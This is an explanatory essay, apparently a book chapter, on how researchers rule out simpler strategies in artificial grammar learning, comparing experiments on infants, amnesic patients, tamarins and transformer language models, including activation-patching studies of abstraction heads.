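Replacing all the words before the test, as in the last row of the table, makes remembered pairs useless but leaves other clues in place. A word occurs twice in a row in 8 of the 20 strings from one of Gomez and Gerken's grammars and in none of the 20 from the other. An infant could therefore have told the grammars apart by listening for immediate repetitions. Gomez and Gerken acknowledge that learners may have abstracted patterns of repeated elements rather than the grammar itself. Experiments with patterns such as ABA directly study the ability to abstract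 such patterns.

### Balancing the fragments

Researchers can also keep the original letters and make the fragments equally familiar in grammatical and ungrammatical strings. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, did this using chunk strength, the average number of times a test string's two-letter and three-letter fragments had appeared in the training strings.

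The string XXVXJ, for example, contains the fragments XX, XV, VX, XJ, XXV, XVX and VXJ. If these had appeared 9, 8, 10, 5, 4, 6 and 0 times in training, its chunk strength would be 42/7 = 6. In the experiment, the grammatical test strings had an average chunk strength of 7.2 and the ungrammatical ones 7.0. Chunk strength was high for half of each set and low for the other half. The table shows how often 18 people with normal memory accepted each kind of string.

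| | High chunk strength | Low chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Ungrammatical | 54.9% | 28.1% |

Grammatical strings usually also contain more familiar fragments, so an ordinary test comes close to comparing grammatical strings with high chunk strength, which people accepted 64.6% of the time, with ungrammatical strings with low chunk strength, which they accepted 28.1% of the time. That 36.5-point gap mixes sensitivity to grammaticality with familiarity with fragments. Among strings with high chunk strength, grammaticality made a difference of only 9.7 points. Across all the strings, people accepted 63.5% of the grammatical ones and 41.5% of the ungrammatical ones, even though average chunk strength was almost equal. They must have been using something besides the average frequency of pairs and triples.

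Knowlton and Squire point out that people might have learned fragments longer than three letters, or found some letter groups more memorable than others, so they need not have learned the grammar. They therefore ran another experiment in which the letters changed between training and test. People still performed above chance, but less well than with the original letters. This suggests they had learned both something abstract and something about particular letters, although repetition patterns could again explain some of the abstract part.

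Eleven patients with amnesia showed almost the same pattern of judgements as other people in the balanced test. In a separate experiment, however, nine of them were worse than other people at recognising which fragments had appeared in training (57.7% correct against 67.4%), so they could not readily recall what had guided their judgements.

A test balanced on a statistic such as chunk strength can show whether a learner relies on that statistic. It can't show that the learner has a rule, because an unmeasured statistic may explain any remaining success. It also can't show whether the learner has worked out why the experimenter is presenting the strings. The strings have no meaning or use, so a learner who had worked this out would accept the same ones as a learner who had only learned the grammar.

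Setting a correct baseline also takes some care. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* reports that untrained people did not respond randomly to the test strings, because incidental features of the strings swayed their judgements. Control groups that had studied randomised strings showed fewer such biases. Infants can have preferences of this kind too. Johnson describes five-month-olds who, without any learning phase, looked longer at random sequences of shapes than at structured ones, so a similar preference in earlier studies may not have been a sign of learning.

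### Artificial languages for language models

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, adapted three artificial-language experiments for OpenAI's gpt-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. They put the learning material in the context and compared the models' answers with published results from people.

The first experiment taught the models the plurals of nine invented nouns. Some nouns took the regular ending "-ka", as in "mawgka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to form the plurals of six new nouns. Because the regular nouns also appeared most often, the share of nouns that take "-ka" differs from the share of plural occurrences that end in it.

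| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nouns taking "-ka" | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of plural occurrences ending in "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults' use of "-ka" on new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children's use | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini's use | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o's use | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The average rates for o3-mini are very close to the share of occurrences, which Ma and Xu interpret as adult-like probability matching. But the individual runs fell into two groups, with some using "-ka" throughout and others rarely or never, so the average doesn't describe a typical run. The rates for gpt-4o fell sharply when most of the nouns were exceptions, which suggests that it was sensitive to the number of regular nouns. However, they were well below both statistics, so neither fully explains them.

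Each percentage for the models comes from 15 runs, five on each of three orderings of the material. Repeated runs on the same ordering are not fully independent, particularly for gpt-4o, which Ma and Xu set to minimise random variation. The 15 runs therefore provide less evidence than 15 people would.

In the second experiment, each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase had a marker word followed by a content word of the matching class. The models read 24 correct sentences and judged 96 others, half of them ungrammatical. People almost never accepted sentences with the words in the wrong order, but had trouble learning which markers went with which content words. The models, by contrast, never accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but gpt-4o accepted only about 60% of the grammatical ones and o3-mini rejected nearly everything.

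In many runs, o3-mini's explanations described comparing each sentence with the examples and rejecting any that did not match exactly. A model's account of its own method is weak evidence, but here the answers were consistent with it. Exact matching is stricter than the test required. Knowing which word classes can appear next to each other would have been enough to pass, because every type of ungrammatical sentence contained a pair of neighbouring word classes that never occurred in a correct one.

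In the third experiment, the models judged strings from two finite-state grammars, one simpler than the other, and were told after each answer whether it was right. They saw 120 strings for each grammar, while people saw 480. Both models improved as they went along and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had.

Ma and Xu conclude that models and people may share mechanisms for learning sequences, but both could have improved just by learning which letter pairs are common. Each incorrect string was a correct one with a single letter changed, as when XXVJ became XXTJ. Such a change will often create a pair that correct strings rarely or never contain. Knowlton and Squire had set out to remove this confound. Balancing the chunk strength of the correct and incorrect strings would test whether learning pairs explains the improvement.

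### Transformers that track longer fragments

Researchers can go further with models they train themselves, because they know exactly what those models have seen. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained transformers on thousands of small random languages. A finite-state grammar with 4 to 12 states generated each language, and each problem contained 10 to 20 strings. The test languages differed from the training languages, so the models had to learn each one from its context.

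An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A 2-gram model uses the same transitional probabilities as the infant studies. A 3-gram model conditions on the previous two tokens:

P(z after xy) = (number of times xyz occurs) / (number of times xy occurs)

In an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found heads that search the context for earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. They work like an induction circuit, which matches only the last token. The matching head selected tokens by the pair before them, whereas a model that had inferred the grammar might be expected to select them by the grammar state that generated them.

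The researchers also compared the transformers' predictions with those of simpler models, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for no overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were on average 0.36 from the true probabilities but 0.21 from a 3-gram model's predictions. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that was given only how often each token had appeared and how often it had followed the last one or two tokens. Two transformers trained from different random starting points differed by 0.11.

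This is good evidence that the transformers relied heavily on fragment statistics, but it doesn't rule out that they also inferred something about the grammar. The researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether two positions in a string came from the same grammar state, and they could do this more accurately for the transformer than for other architectures. A short sample also leaves the true grammar uncertain, so even an ideal learner would not match the true probabilities. There is no known efficient way to calculate the ideal learner's predictions for these languages, so nobody knows how close they would be to a 3-gram model's.

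Fragment statistics may also help models predict ordinary text, not just artificial languages. When Akyürek and colleagues built heads that match one, two and three preceding tokens into a 340-million-parameter transformer, its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) fell by 6.7%.

### Symbols absent from the training data

Researchers who study infants use invented words because the babies cannot have heard them before, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison explains in *Babies fish for words in a sea of chatter*. But "golabu" and "bidaku" have appeared in scientific papers and news stories for decades, so a language model may have already read the words, along with the experiment and its results.

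Tests of models therefore need symbols absent from the training data, a control that tests of infants don't require. Ma and Xu reused invented nouns from the original studies, including "mawg" and "tomber". gpt-4o's poor results on plurals don't suggest that it had memorised the answers, but newly generated words would have ruled this out.

A newly invented word can still consist of familiar tokens, some more common in the training data than others. The earlier experiments on repeated sequences showed that models copy rare tokens less accurately than common ones. Entirely new tokens would be a stricter control, but they are impractical in a finished model because it has never learned to use them. Researchers can instead generate new words for every run and match the two sets of test items on how common their tokens are. They can also swap the roles of the items between runs, as Saffran and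 colleagues did when "pigola" was a word for some infants and a part-word for others. A further run with the learning material shuffled would show which test items the model favours regardless of the material's order.

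## Testing a rule on items never seen before

Replacing every item before the test removes many statistics that a learner could otherwise use, including some that an experimenter would not have thought to balance. A learner who has heard "ga ti ga" and now hears "wo fe wo" has no record of how often "fe" follows "wo", and can connect the two sequences only through their arrangement of same and different syllables. Gary Marcus and three colleagues used this design with seven-month-old infants in 1999. Larger studies have since failed to reproduce their result, but researchers have adopted the design for neural networks, and many language models now pass the test.

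### Three experiments with new syllables

In the first experiment, 16 infants listened to a synthetic voice for about two minutes. One group heard sequences in the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The other group heard ABB sequences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The test sequences contained only new syllables. Two followed ABA ("wo fe wo" and "de ko de") and two followed ABB ("wo fe fe" and "de ko ko"). The researchers measured looking time the same way as in the 1996 study of syllable streams.

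As in that study, all the infants heard the same test sequences, each consistent for one group and inconsistent for the other.

The table gives average looking times in seconds for all three experiments, each with 16 infants. The effect sizes come from *ManyBabies 3*, the plan by Visser, Geambasu and colleagues for a large replication. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

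| Patterns compared | Consistent sequences | Inconsistent sequences | Infants who looked longer at inconsistent ones | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 | 9.0 | 15 | 1.13 |
| ABA and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 5.6 | 7.35 | 15 | 0.76 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 | 8.5 | 16 | 1.19 |

The infants in the first experiment could not have used transitional probabilities to tell consistent sequences from inconsistent ones, because the test syllables were new and the infants had never heard any of the test pairs. Remembering whole sequences would not have helped either. Counting syllables would not have helped because every sequence had three.

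But infants in the first experiment could have learned the order of voiced and unvoiced sounds without noticing that a syllable repeated. The vocal cords vibrate for the "g" in "ga" but not for the "t" in "ti", so "ga ti ga" runs voiced, unvoiced, voiced. "Wo fe wo" has the same order and "wo fe fe" does not. In the second experiment, every syllable in the learning phase began with a voiced consonant, as in "le di le", so that phase gave no information about the order of voiced and unvoiced sounds. The test mixed the two kinds, as in "ba po ba" and "ko ga ko".

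An infant could have passed both earlier experiments by listening for doubled syllables, because an ABB sequence contains the same syllable twice in a row and an ABA sequence does not. The same clue had weakened Gomez and Gerken's experiment with replaced words. The third experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, and the infants still told them apart.

Marcus and colleagues acknowledged in a note that even this left a gap. An infant could tell ABB from AAB by attending only to the last two syllables, which match in ABB and differ in AAB. They replied that such an infant could not have passed the 1996 test, which used a continuous stream of syllables. That reply is weak because different infants took that test and its stream had no sentence endings to attend to.

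### A rule or a repetition detector

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables, which are placeholders that any syllable can fill. The rule for ABA would be that the third syllable is the same as the first, whatever the first is. On this view, infants have at least two learning mechanisms, one that tracks statistics and one that manipulates variables.

A rival account requires less learning. In 2009 Endress, Nespor and Mehler suggested that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting when items are identical, and it appears to respond most strongly to immediate repetition. An infant with such a mechanism would detect a doubled syllable automatically, even among unfamiliar syllables, and might notice when the doubling disappeared or moved from the end of a sequence to the start.

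Visser and colleagues collect much evidence that immediate repetition is special. Newborns distinguished ABB from ABC, which has no repetition, but did not distinguish ABA from ABC. With abstract shapes, eight-month-olds learned only ABB, and eleven-month-olds learned ABB and AAB but not ABA. When twelve-month-olds had to learn AAB and ABA at the same time, monolingual infants learned only AAB, while bilingual infants learned both. The pattern has exceptions, such as seven-month-olds who learned both ABA and ABB from pictures of dogs and cats.

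The two accounts are similar, because a mechanism that detects the repetition of an unknown syllable must store the first syllable and compare the second with it, and Marcus and colleagues argued that this already requires something like a rule. The accounts disagree about what the infant gained from the two minutes of listening. The infant would have learned a rule in that time if the first account is right, but if the second is right, the infant could already detect repetition and only became familiar with one arrangement. A test on new syllables cannot distinguish between the accounts, because a rule and a repetition detector would both work on any syllable.

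### The failed replications

Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), a team from four laboratories, repeated the study with the original recordings, patterns and procedure, but with 96 seven-month-olds. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, they report that the infants looked equally long at consistent and inconsistent sequences.

The larger replication, *ManyBabies 3*, repeated the second of the three experiments with 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. The organisers made new recordings meant to sound reasonably natural to infants from many language backgrounds, and registered their analyses in advance. Looking times did not differ significantly, and a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, found strong evidence that there was none. Age, multilingual upbringing and the method of measuring attention made no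 significant difference. Of the laboratories' 31 samples, 30 showed no evidence of rule learning when analysed separately. *Brief Report*, a follow-up on 86 of these infants, tested them twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence of rule learning.

Other published studies had looked more favourable. Visser and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 91 studies with an average effect of 0.25, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. Such averages tend to be too high because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The individual results ranged from strong preferences for the new pattern to strong preferences for the familiar one. If some infants in a group prefer novelty and others prefer familiarity, their looking times can cancel out, so the null results do not prove that infants cannot detect the patterns. But the 1999 looking times are no longer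 good evidence that infants can learn such a rule in two minutes.

The design still works. If a learner treats consistent and inconsistent sequences of new items differently, statistics about the old items cannot be the reason. The replications put in doubt whether infants show this difference, but they don't affect what would follow if they did. It is much easier to establish whether a language model shows the difference, because an experimenter can run thousands of new sequences and read the probabilities directly.

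### Neural networks and identity rules

Marcus and colleagues also tested a simple recurrent network, a neural network that reads words one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. It could not tell consistent sequences from inconsistent ones. Each input word had its own connection weights, so training on "ga" and "ti" did not change the weights for "wo". The researchers attributed the failure to the popular designs of the time, which they thought lacked any way to represent variables, and not to neural networks in general.

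Their result set off a long dispute, which Weyde and Kopparti (2018) review in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*. Some critics trained a network to recognise repeated items before giving it the ABA and ABB sequences. One reported perfect accuracy, but on only four test items, and another researcher could not recreate the result. Others changed the architecture or the training method. A later study failed to replicate one of these models and found that others did not generalise. Other critics then contested that study.

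Part of the trouble was that most studies tested only whether a network responded differently, on average, to the two kinds of sequence. Weyde and Kopparti wanted correct answers, arguing that a network that has learned an identity rule from clean data should apply it every time.

The experiment used 12 letters, half for training the networks and half for testing them. Four common types of network learned to sort the training sequences into ABA and ABB without error, but scored 50% on the new letters, the same as guessing. When three types had to predict the third letter, all scored 0%. Random guessing would have scored about 8%, but the networks did worse because they mostly predicted letters they had seen in training.

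To test whether the unfamiliar letters were the problem, Weyde and Kopparti tried a related task in which training and test shared all 12 letters and only the sequences differed. "Ede" could be in the training set, for instance, and "ded" in the test. The networks still scored 50%, because they had nothing that would lead them to compare letters in different positions.

Weyde and Kopparti therefore built the comparison into the network by adding units that compute the absolute difference between two inputs, which is zero when the inputs are the same. With a suitable arrangement of these units, networks classified and predicted artificial sequences perfectly. But this success also supported Marcus's side of the argument, because the designers had supplied the crucial step themselves.

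Attention, a standard part of transformers, compares tokens by matching queries with keys. Yang and colleagues, who ran the ABA and ABB experiment on Llama3-70B, suggest that this comparison may be one reason transformers can learn such rules. Nobody added attention to transformers for that purpose, and the first tests of pretrained transformers found that training does not necessarily teach a model to use it that way.

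### Early models fail the sameness test

Thoma and Roth (2022), in *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?*, copied the infant design as closely as they could. They tested three pretrained models: BERT, XLNet and GPT-2. Each context contained 16 sequences of three tokens, all in the same pattern, and the test sequence used different tokens. Instead of looking time, they measured surprisal over the second and third tokens of the test sequence:

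S = −log2 P(second token) − log2 P(third token)

A model that had picked up the pattern should assign lower surprisal to sequences that follow it. The table shows average surprisal in bits. Paired ABA and ABB sequences begin with the same two tokens, so the difference in the last column comes from the third token.

| Model | Pattern in the context | ABA test sequences | ABB test sequences | Difference (ABA − ABB) |
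|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ABA | 70.16 | 68.41 | 1.75 |
| BERT | ABB | 71.09 | 69.41 | 1.68 |
| XLNet | ABA | 41.95 | 40.26 | 1.69 |
| XLNet | ABB | 41.88 | 40.26 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2 | ABA | 57.69 | 57.60 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | ABB | 57.63 | 57.54 | 0.09 |

The difference should have been negative after ABA examples and positive after ABB examples. Instead, it was positive in every row and hardly changed with the context, so all three models favoured ABB in both cases. They would all have passed a test that used only ABB examples. For this reason, Marcus and colleagues had trained one group of infants on each pattern.

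The models did find ABC sequences the most surprising, as expected, but Thoma and Roth rightly treat this as weak evidence that the models follow the pattern. The third token of an ABC sequence is new, while in the other patterns it has just appeared, so a tendency to repeat recent tokens could explain the result. They also tried sequences that had occurred at least 20 times in samples of text like the models' training data, which changed the surprisal but did not make the models follow the pattern.

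In an informal trial, Thoma and Roth gave lines such as "an ba: an ba an" to the largest GPT-3 model, which continued them correctly with new syllables. Smaller versions failed. Thoma and Roth suggested that size might matter, though the prompt's layout had also changed.

Later results support the idea that scale matters. Yang and colleagues tested 13 openly available models on ABA and ABB with up to ten examples in the context. With ten examples, the nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect, while the four GPT-2 models did poorly. The biggest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 model about 2 billion, so parameter count probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the amount of training data may matter more. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that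 even a two-layer model learned to continue sequences built from abstract templates when it was trained only on such sequences.

### From tokens to roles and back

Llama3-70B scored 95%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two tokens of the unfinished sequence. Yang and colleagues call the model Llama-3.1 70B in the latest version of their study.

Ordinary induction heads cannot explain this score. The prompts had a caret between tokens and a line break after each example, so with the infants' syllables an ABA prompt would read "ga^ti^ga", "li^na^li" and then "wo^fe^" on successive lines. Because the last token is a caret, an induction head would look for earlier carets and copy what followed them, which was "ti", "ga", "na", "li" or "fe". The correct answer is "wo", which has not yet followed a caret in this prompt.

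Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, identify the role each token plays. At the second "ga", such a head compares that token with the earlier ones in the same example and attends to the match, which is the first item. It passes on mainly the position of the match, not the syllable. The information stored at the second "ga" then amounts to "same as the first item", as it does at the second "li". In "ga ti ti", the head would attend to the second item instead.

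Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the role of the next token. From the end of the prompt, they attend to the last item of each complete example and read the role stored there. In both examples, that role is "same as the first item", so the heads predict it for the missing token.

Retrieval heads in the later layers turn the role back into a token. The first item of the unfinished sequence is "wo", so these heads attend to "wo" and raise its probability.

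The last stage is a form of copying, but the rule determines where to copy from. With an ABB prompt, the same heads would copy from "fe".

### Separating a token from its role

A head that is active when the model answers "wo" might be representing the syllable "wo" or the role "same as the first item". Ordinary prompts cannot separate these possibilities, because the token and the role always go together. Yang and colleagues separated them with pairs of contexts. This pair uses the infants' syllables:

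| Context | Examples | Unfinished sequence | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ga ti ga, li na li | wo fe | ABA | wo |
| 2 | ti ga ga, na li li | fe wo | ABB | wo |

The answer is "wo" in both contexts, but it repeats the first item in context 1 and the second item in context 2. In a procedure called activation patching, the researchers ran the model on context 2, saved the output of one head, and inserted that output while the model read context 1. If the head carries the token, patching should not change the answer, because it is "wo" in both contexts. If the head carries the role, the model should repeat the second item of context 1 and answer "fe".

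The test for retrieval heads used two contexts with the same rule but different answers. Both follow ABA and have the same examples, but one ends in "wo fe" and the other in "fe wo". A head that carries the role should have no effect, while one that carries the token should switch the answer from "wo" to "fe".

The patching score measures how far the model moves towards the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If L is the logit of an answer, the expected new answer is "fe" and the original is "wo", then

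score = [L(fe) − L(wo)] after patching − [L(fe) − L(wo)] before patching

Suppose "wo" leads "fe" by 3 before a head is patched and "fe" leads "wo" by 1 afterwards. The head's score is the change in the lead of "fe", which is 1 − (−3) = 4. A head scores 0 if patching it doesn't change the lead.

Some of the heads that carried roles were in the early layers and had their effect at the last item of each example. Others were in the middle layers and had their effect at the end of the prompt. The heads that carried tokens were in later layers and also had their effect at the end of the prompt. The locations of all three groups matched the proposal. Only a small share of the model's heads had scores that passed a strict statistical test.

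A patching experiment shows that a head can change the answer, but doesn't show whether the head is necessary. The researchers therefore switched heads off one after another, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

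They also checked whether the symbolic induction heads were just ordinary induction heads. A head's symbolic induction score was almost unrelated to its prefix-matching score (a correlation of 0.11) but closely related to its function-vector score (0.86). The heads that carry the rule "same as the first item" therefore seem to be largely the same ones that carry "name the capital" in other tasks.

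### How abstract the mechanism is

Yang and colleagues describe the three stages as a form of symbol processing, and see them as evidence against the view that language models only repeat statistical patterns. They also think both sides of the older dispute were partly right, because networks do not need built-in machinery for symbols but may have to develop their own to reason abstractly.

Several results make the mechanism look less like algebra. The outputs of the heads in the first two stages still contain traces of the particular tokens. They also contain a general representation of the rule, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell ABA from ABB with over 98% accuracy on tokens it had not seen. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model implements a symbolic procedure or approximates one.

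Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, measured how much those traces matter in three smaller models. She gave each model a prompt with one example and patched in the outputs of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten. If these heads carry only the rule, it should not matter whether the two prompts share any tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA reached 83% whether or not they did. With different tokens, patching kept only about 69% of its effect in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B, so the heads' outputs in those two models still depended partly on the specific tokens.

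The symbolic induction heads also seem to rely on layout. With three-item patterns, a head might find the right place in earlier examples by matching either the role of the previous item or the position within the example. Yang and colleagues tested longer patterns such as AABA and ABCB to distinguish the two, and found that the heads mainly represented position. In effect, the model looks up what filled the last slot in earlier examples. This fits Wessel's description of the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". A model might therefore do worse if the examples varied in length or contained extra words, even if the rule stayed the same.

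The same three stages appeared in letter-string analogies, where copying is not enough. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", the model has to work out that "d e f" changes to "d e g". That answer is not in the prompt, so the model has to know the alphabet to find it. Yang and colleagues also found the stages in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The strategy there was similar to the one for ABA and ABB, but different heads often carried it out, and a head's scores on the two kinds of task were weakly or even negatively related.

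### Examples that select a rule

With one example, Gemma 2-2B completed only 17% of ABA sequences correctly, compared with 99% after ten. Wessel found that the extra examples mostly strengthened the leading heads already active after one example, increasing their effects up to eightfold, rather than activating new heads.

Wessel then removed the examples. Given only the equivalent of "wo fe", the model continued with "wo" 1% of the time. When she patched in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten ABA examples, it answered "wo" 56% of the time. When the outputs came from a run with ten ABB examples instead, it answered "fe" 73% of the time. Patching other heads chosen at random had almost no effect.

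These runs shared the tokens of the unfinished sequence, so the patched heads could have carried over some of the answer. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised ABA accuracy only to 18%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the rule. In a second experiment, Wessel avoided this problem by averaging head outputs over many ABA prompts with different tokens, so that no particular answer remained, and adding a scaled-up version of the result to the model's internal state. Accuracy without examples rose to 86%, but was only 13% with the retrieval heads switched off.

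So the model could already follow either rule before it saw an example, and the examples determined which one it used. This is closer to recognising a task known from training than to learning a new one, even though every token was arbitrary. The two accounts of infant learning disagreed over the same question of whether the rule was new or already known. Researchers have answered it for a small language model by examining the model's internals, which they could not do with infants. The finding covers two simple rules and may not extend to rules that rarely occur in ordinary text.

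The models also did better on immediate repetition. After one example, Gemma 2-2B was right on 57% of ABB and 17% of ABA sequences, and Qwen 3-4B on 55% and 27%. Many infant studies reported a similar advantage for doubled items. The models' advantage may have a simpler cause, since the token that completes ABB is the most recent one apart from the separators.

### When every symbol changes its meaning

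*In-Context Algebra* tests richer rules than ABA and ABB, using symbols whose meaning changes from one problem to the next. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "pp = e". Each letter stands for an element of a group, a set in which any two elements combine to give another under fixed laws. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition.

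One of the examples in the study is equivalent to addition on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4. Its facts include pf = p, pp = e, pn = f, ee = n and ae = f, and the question is "pe =". The facts fit if f is 0, p is 1, e is 2, a is 3 and n is 4, so the answer is "a", because 1 + 2 = 3.

A solver can also reach the answer by elimination, without assigning any numbers. In a group, combining p with different elements must give different results. The first three facts give p, e and f as results of combining p with other elements, which rules them out. The fact ee = n rules out n in the same way, because it also has e on the right but a different element on the left, so "a" is the only one of the five letters left.

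Many questions can be answered by more than one method, some easier than others. If the context contains both "dp = p" and "dc = c", a model could answer "dp =" by copying the first fact. It could also conclude from the second that d is the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does on the clock. Both methods give "p". The researchers therefore built five sets of test questions, each meant to provide the facts for one method and rule out easier methods. The table shows accuracy in per cent for contexts of 50 and 100 facts.

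| Method that the facts allow | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the same fact | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Copying the fact with its two letters swapped | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Recognising the identity | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Eliminating impossible answers | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Chaining several facts together | 60.2 | 56.5 |

An overall average would have hidden most of this, because in contexts of 200 facts, a model with no grasp of groups could score about 90% by copying. The letters have no fixed meaning, so a model can't rely on associations learned in training, but it can still copy from the context. Testing for more than copying requires questions that copying can't answer. The model was nearly perfect on those too when it had enough facts.

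Inside the main model, a single attention head did nearly all the copying. When the researchers inserted a false fact alongside the true one, the head promoted both answers, so its copying did not depend on whether an answer obeyed the laws of the group. The same head also helped with questions that contained the identity. It lowered the probability of the identity's letter while another head raised the probability of both letters in the question, making the correct letter the most likely answer. Labelling it only as a copying head would therefore miss its part in a more abstract method.

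During training, copying appeared first, in a sudden improvement. Elimination and recognising the identity then improved gradually, and chaining came last. The researchers suggest that the later methods build on copying. That is plausible, but the order alone is weak evidence. The HAPAX experiment found that induction heads were not necessary for function-vector heads, even though induction heads usually appear first.

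The model was also nearly perfect on eight-element groups that were absent from its training. It did well on some structures that obey fewer laws, worse on others, and failed on tables of arbitrary results. A sound method should fail on arbitrary tables, because their known entries give no information about the missing ones. These transformers were trained only on such problems, so the study shows what the architecture can learn, not what a general language model does with unfamiliar symbols.

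The ABA test has no equivalent of the elimination questions. Its correct answer is always one of the two tokens in the unfinished sequence, so the test can only show that the model chose the right one to repeat. It also can't identify which rule the model is following. After "ga ti ga", the rule may be "end on the opening syllable" or "keep alternating", and both give "wo" after "wo fe". More three-syllable sequences, even with new syllables, would not distinguish these rules. With four places to fill, a model that alternates would produce "wo fe wo fe", while one that returns to the opening syllable would put "wo" last.

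## Ruling out simpler strategies in animal sequence learning

Longer sequences can separate rules that three-syllable sequences cannot, but they also give a learner more ways to succeed. Researchers learned this by testing, from 2004, whether monkeys and songbirds could tell AABB from ABAB. They thought this required a kind of grammar that every human language needs, but much simpler strategies also worked. To find out which one an animal was using, they needed probe strings that could tell the strategies apart, and they had to analyse each animal's answers separately.

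In these experiments, A and B stand for kinds of sound rather than particular sounds, so AABB means two different A sounds followed by two different B sounds.

### Why AABB seemed to need a grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by the patterns they can produce. Finite-state grammars, the diagrams of lettered arrows behind Reber's letter strings, rank lowest. A finite-state grammar can produce (AB)ⁿ, which is AB repeated n times, by looping back to the start after each B. But it cannot produce every string of the form AⁿBⁿ, n As followed by n Bs, without also producing other strings. Matching the number of Bs to the number of As requires keeping count of the As, and a diagram with a fixed number of points can do that only up to a fixed limit.

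A phrase-structure grammar, one rank higher, can put one string inside another. Inserting AB into the middle of another AB makes AABB, and inserting a third makes AAABBB. English speakers do something similar in "the dog the boy fed barked", where "the boy fed" sits inside "the dog barked".

Fitch and Hauser (2004) used this contrast to test cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The A sounds were eight syllables in a woman's voice, and the B sounds were eight in a man's voice. There were two groups of ten monkeys, and each group listened for 20 minutes in the evening to 60 strings of one pattern. Each string was four or six syllables long. The next morning, the researchers played new strings of both patterns and recorded whether each monkey turned towards the loudspeaker. They also tested university students on the same strings.

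| Pattern heard first | Monkeys' looks to strings that broke it | Monkeys' looks to strings that followed it | Students' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 72% | 34% | 93% |
| AABB | 29% | 31% | 85% |

Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins can learn patterns between neighbouring sounds but not phrase structure. They knew success with phrase structure would have been hard to interpret, because a finite-state grammar can produce any finite set of strings. They considered failure more informative, provided the monkeys could do a closely matched task.

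But the tamarins' failure is hard to interpret too. The monkeys that had heard AABB could have passed without learning any phrase structure, because the test strings that broke the pattern contained a B followed by an A, a transition with zero probability in the training strings. An inability to nest one phrase in another doesn't explain why the monkeys missed it.

The students' success is no better as evidence of phrase structure. Perruchet and Rey, in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, repeated the experiment with people and found that participants learned the language without using its nested structure. When the researchers changed the procedure to require that structure, participants showed no learning.

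### A strategy without counting or nesting

Suppose an animal rejects any string in which an A comes directly after a B. It accepts AABB, whose transitions are AA, AB and BB, and rejects ABAB, which contains the transition BA. To follow this rule, the animal needs to remember only the last sound it heard.

Longer strings don't help to detect this strategy. AⁿBⁿ never contains BA, while (AB)ⁿ contains it n − 1 times. An animal that only checked for BA would therefore sort the two patterns perfectly for any n above 1, without counting or matching anything.

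The strategy fails on strings outside the two patterns. An animal using it would accept AAAB, AAAA and BBBB because none of them contains BA, whereas an animal that required equal numbers of As and Bs would reject all three. The table compares this strategy with others that also separate AABB from ABAB.

| Strategy | AAAB | AAAA | BBBB | ABBA | BAAB | AAABBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept As followed by equally many Bs | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
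| Reject anything containing BA | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Accept if it starts with AA | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Accept if it ends in BB | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Accept if it contains AA anywhere | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The last column is the least useful, because every strategy accepts AAABBB. An animal could use any of these strategies to sort longer strings correctly, so its success doesn't show that it has grasped a general grammar.

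### Starlings and the trouble with averages

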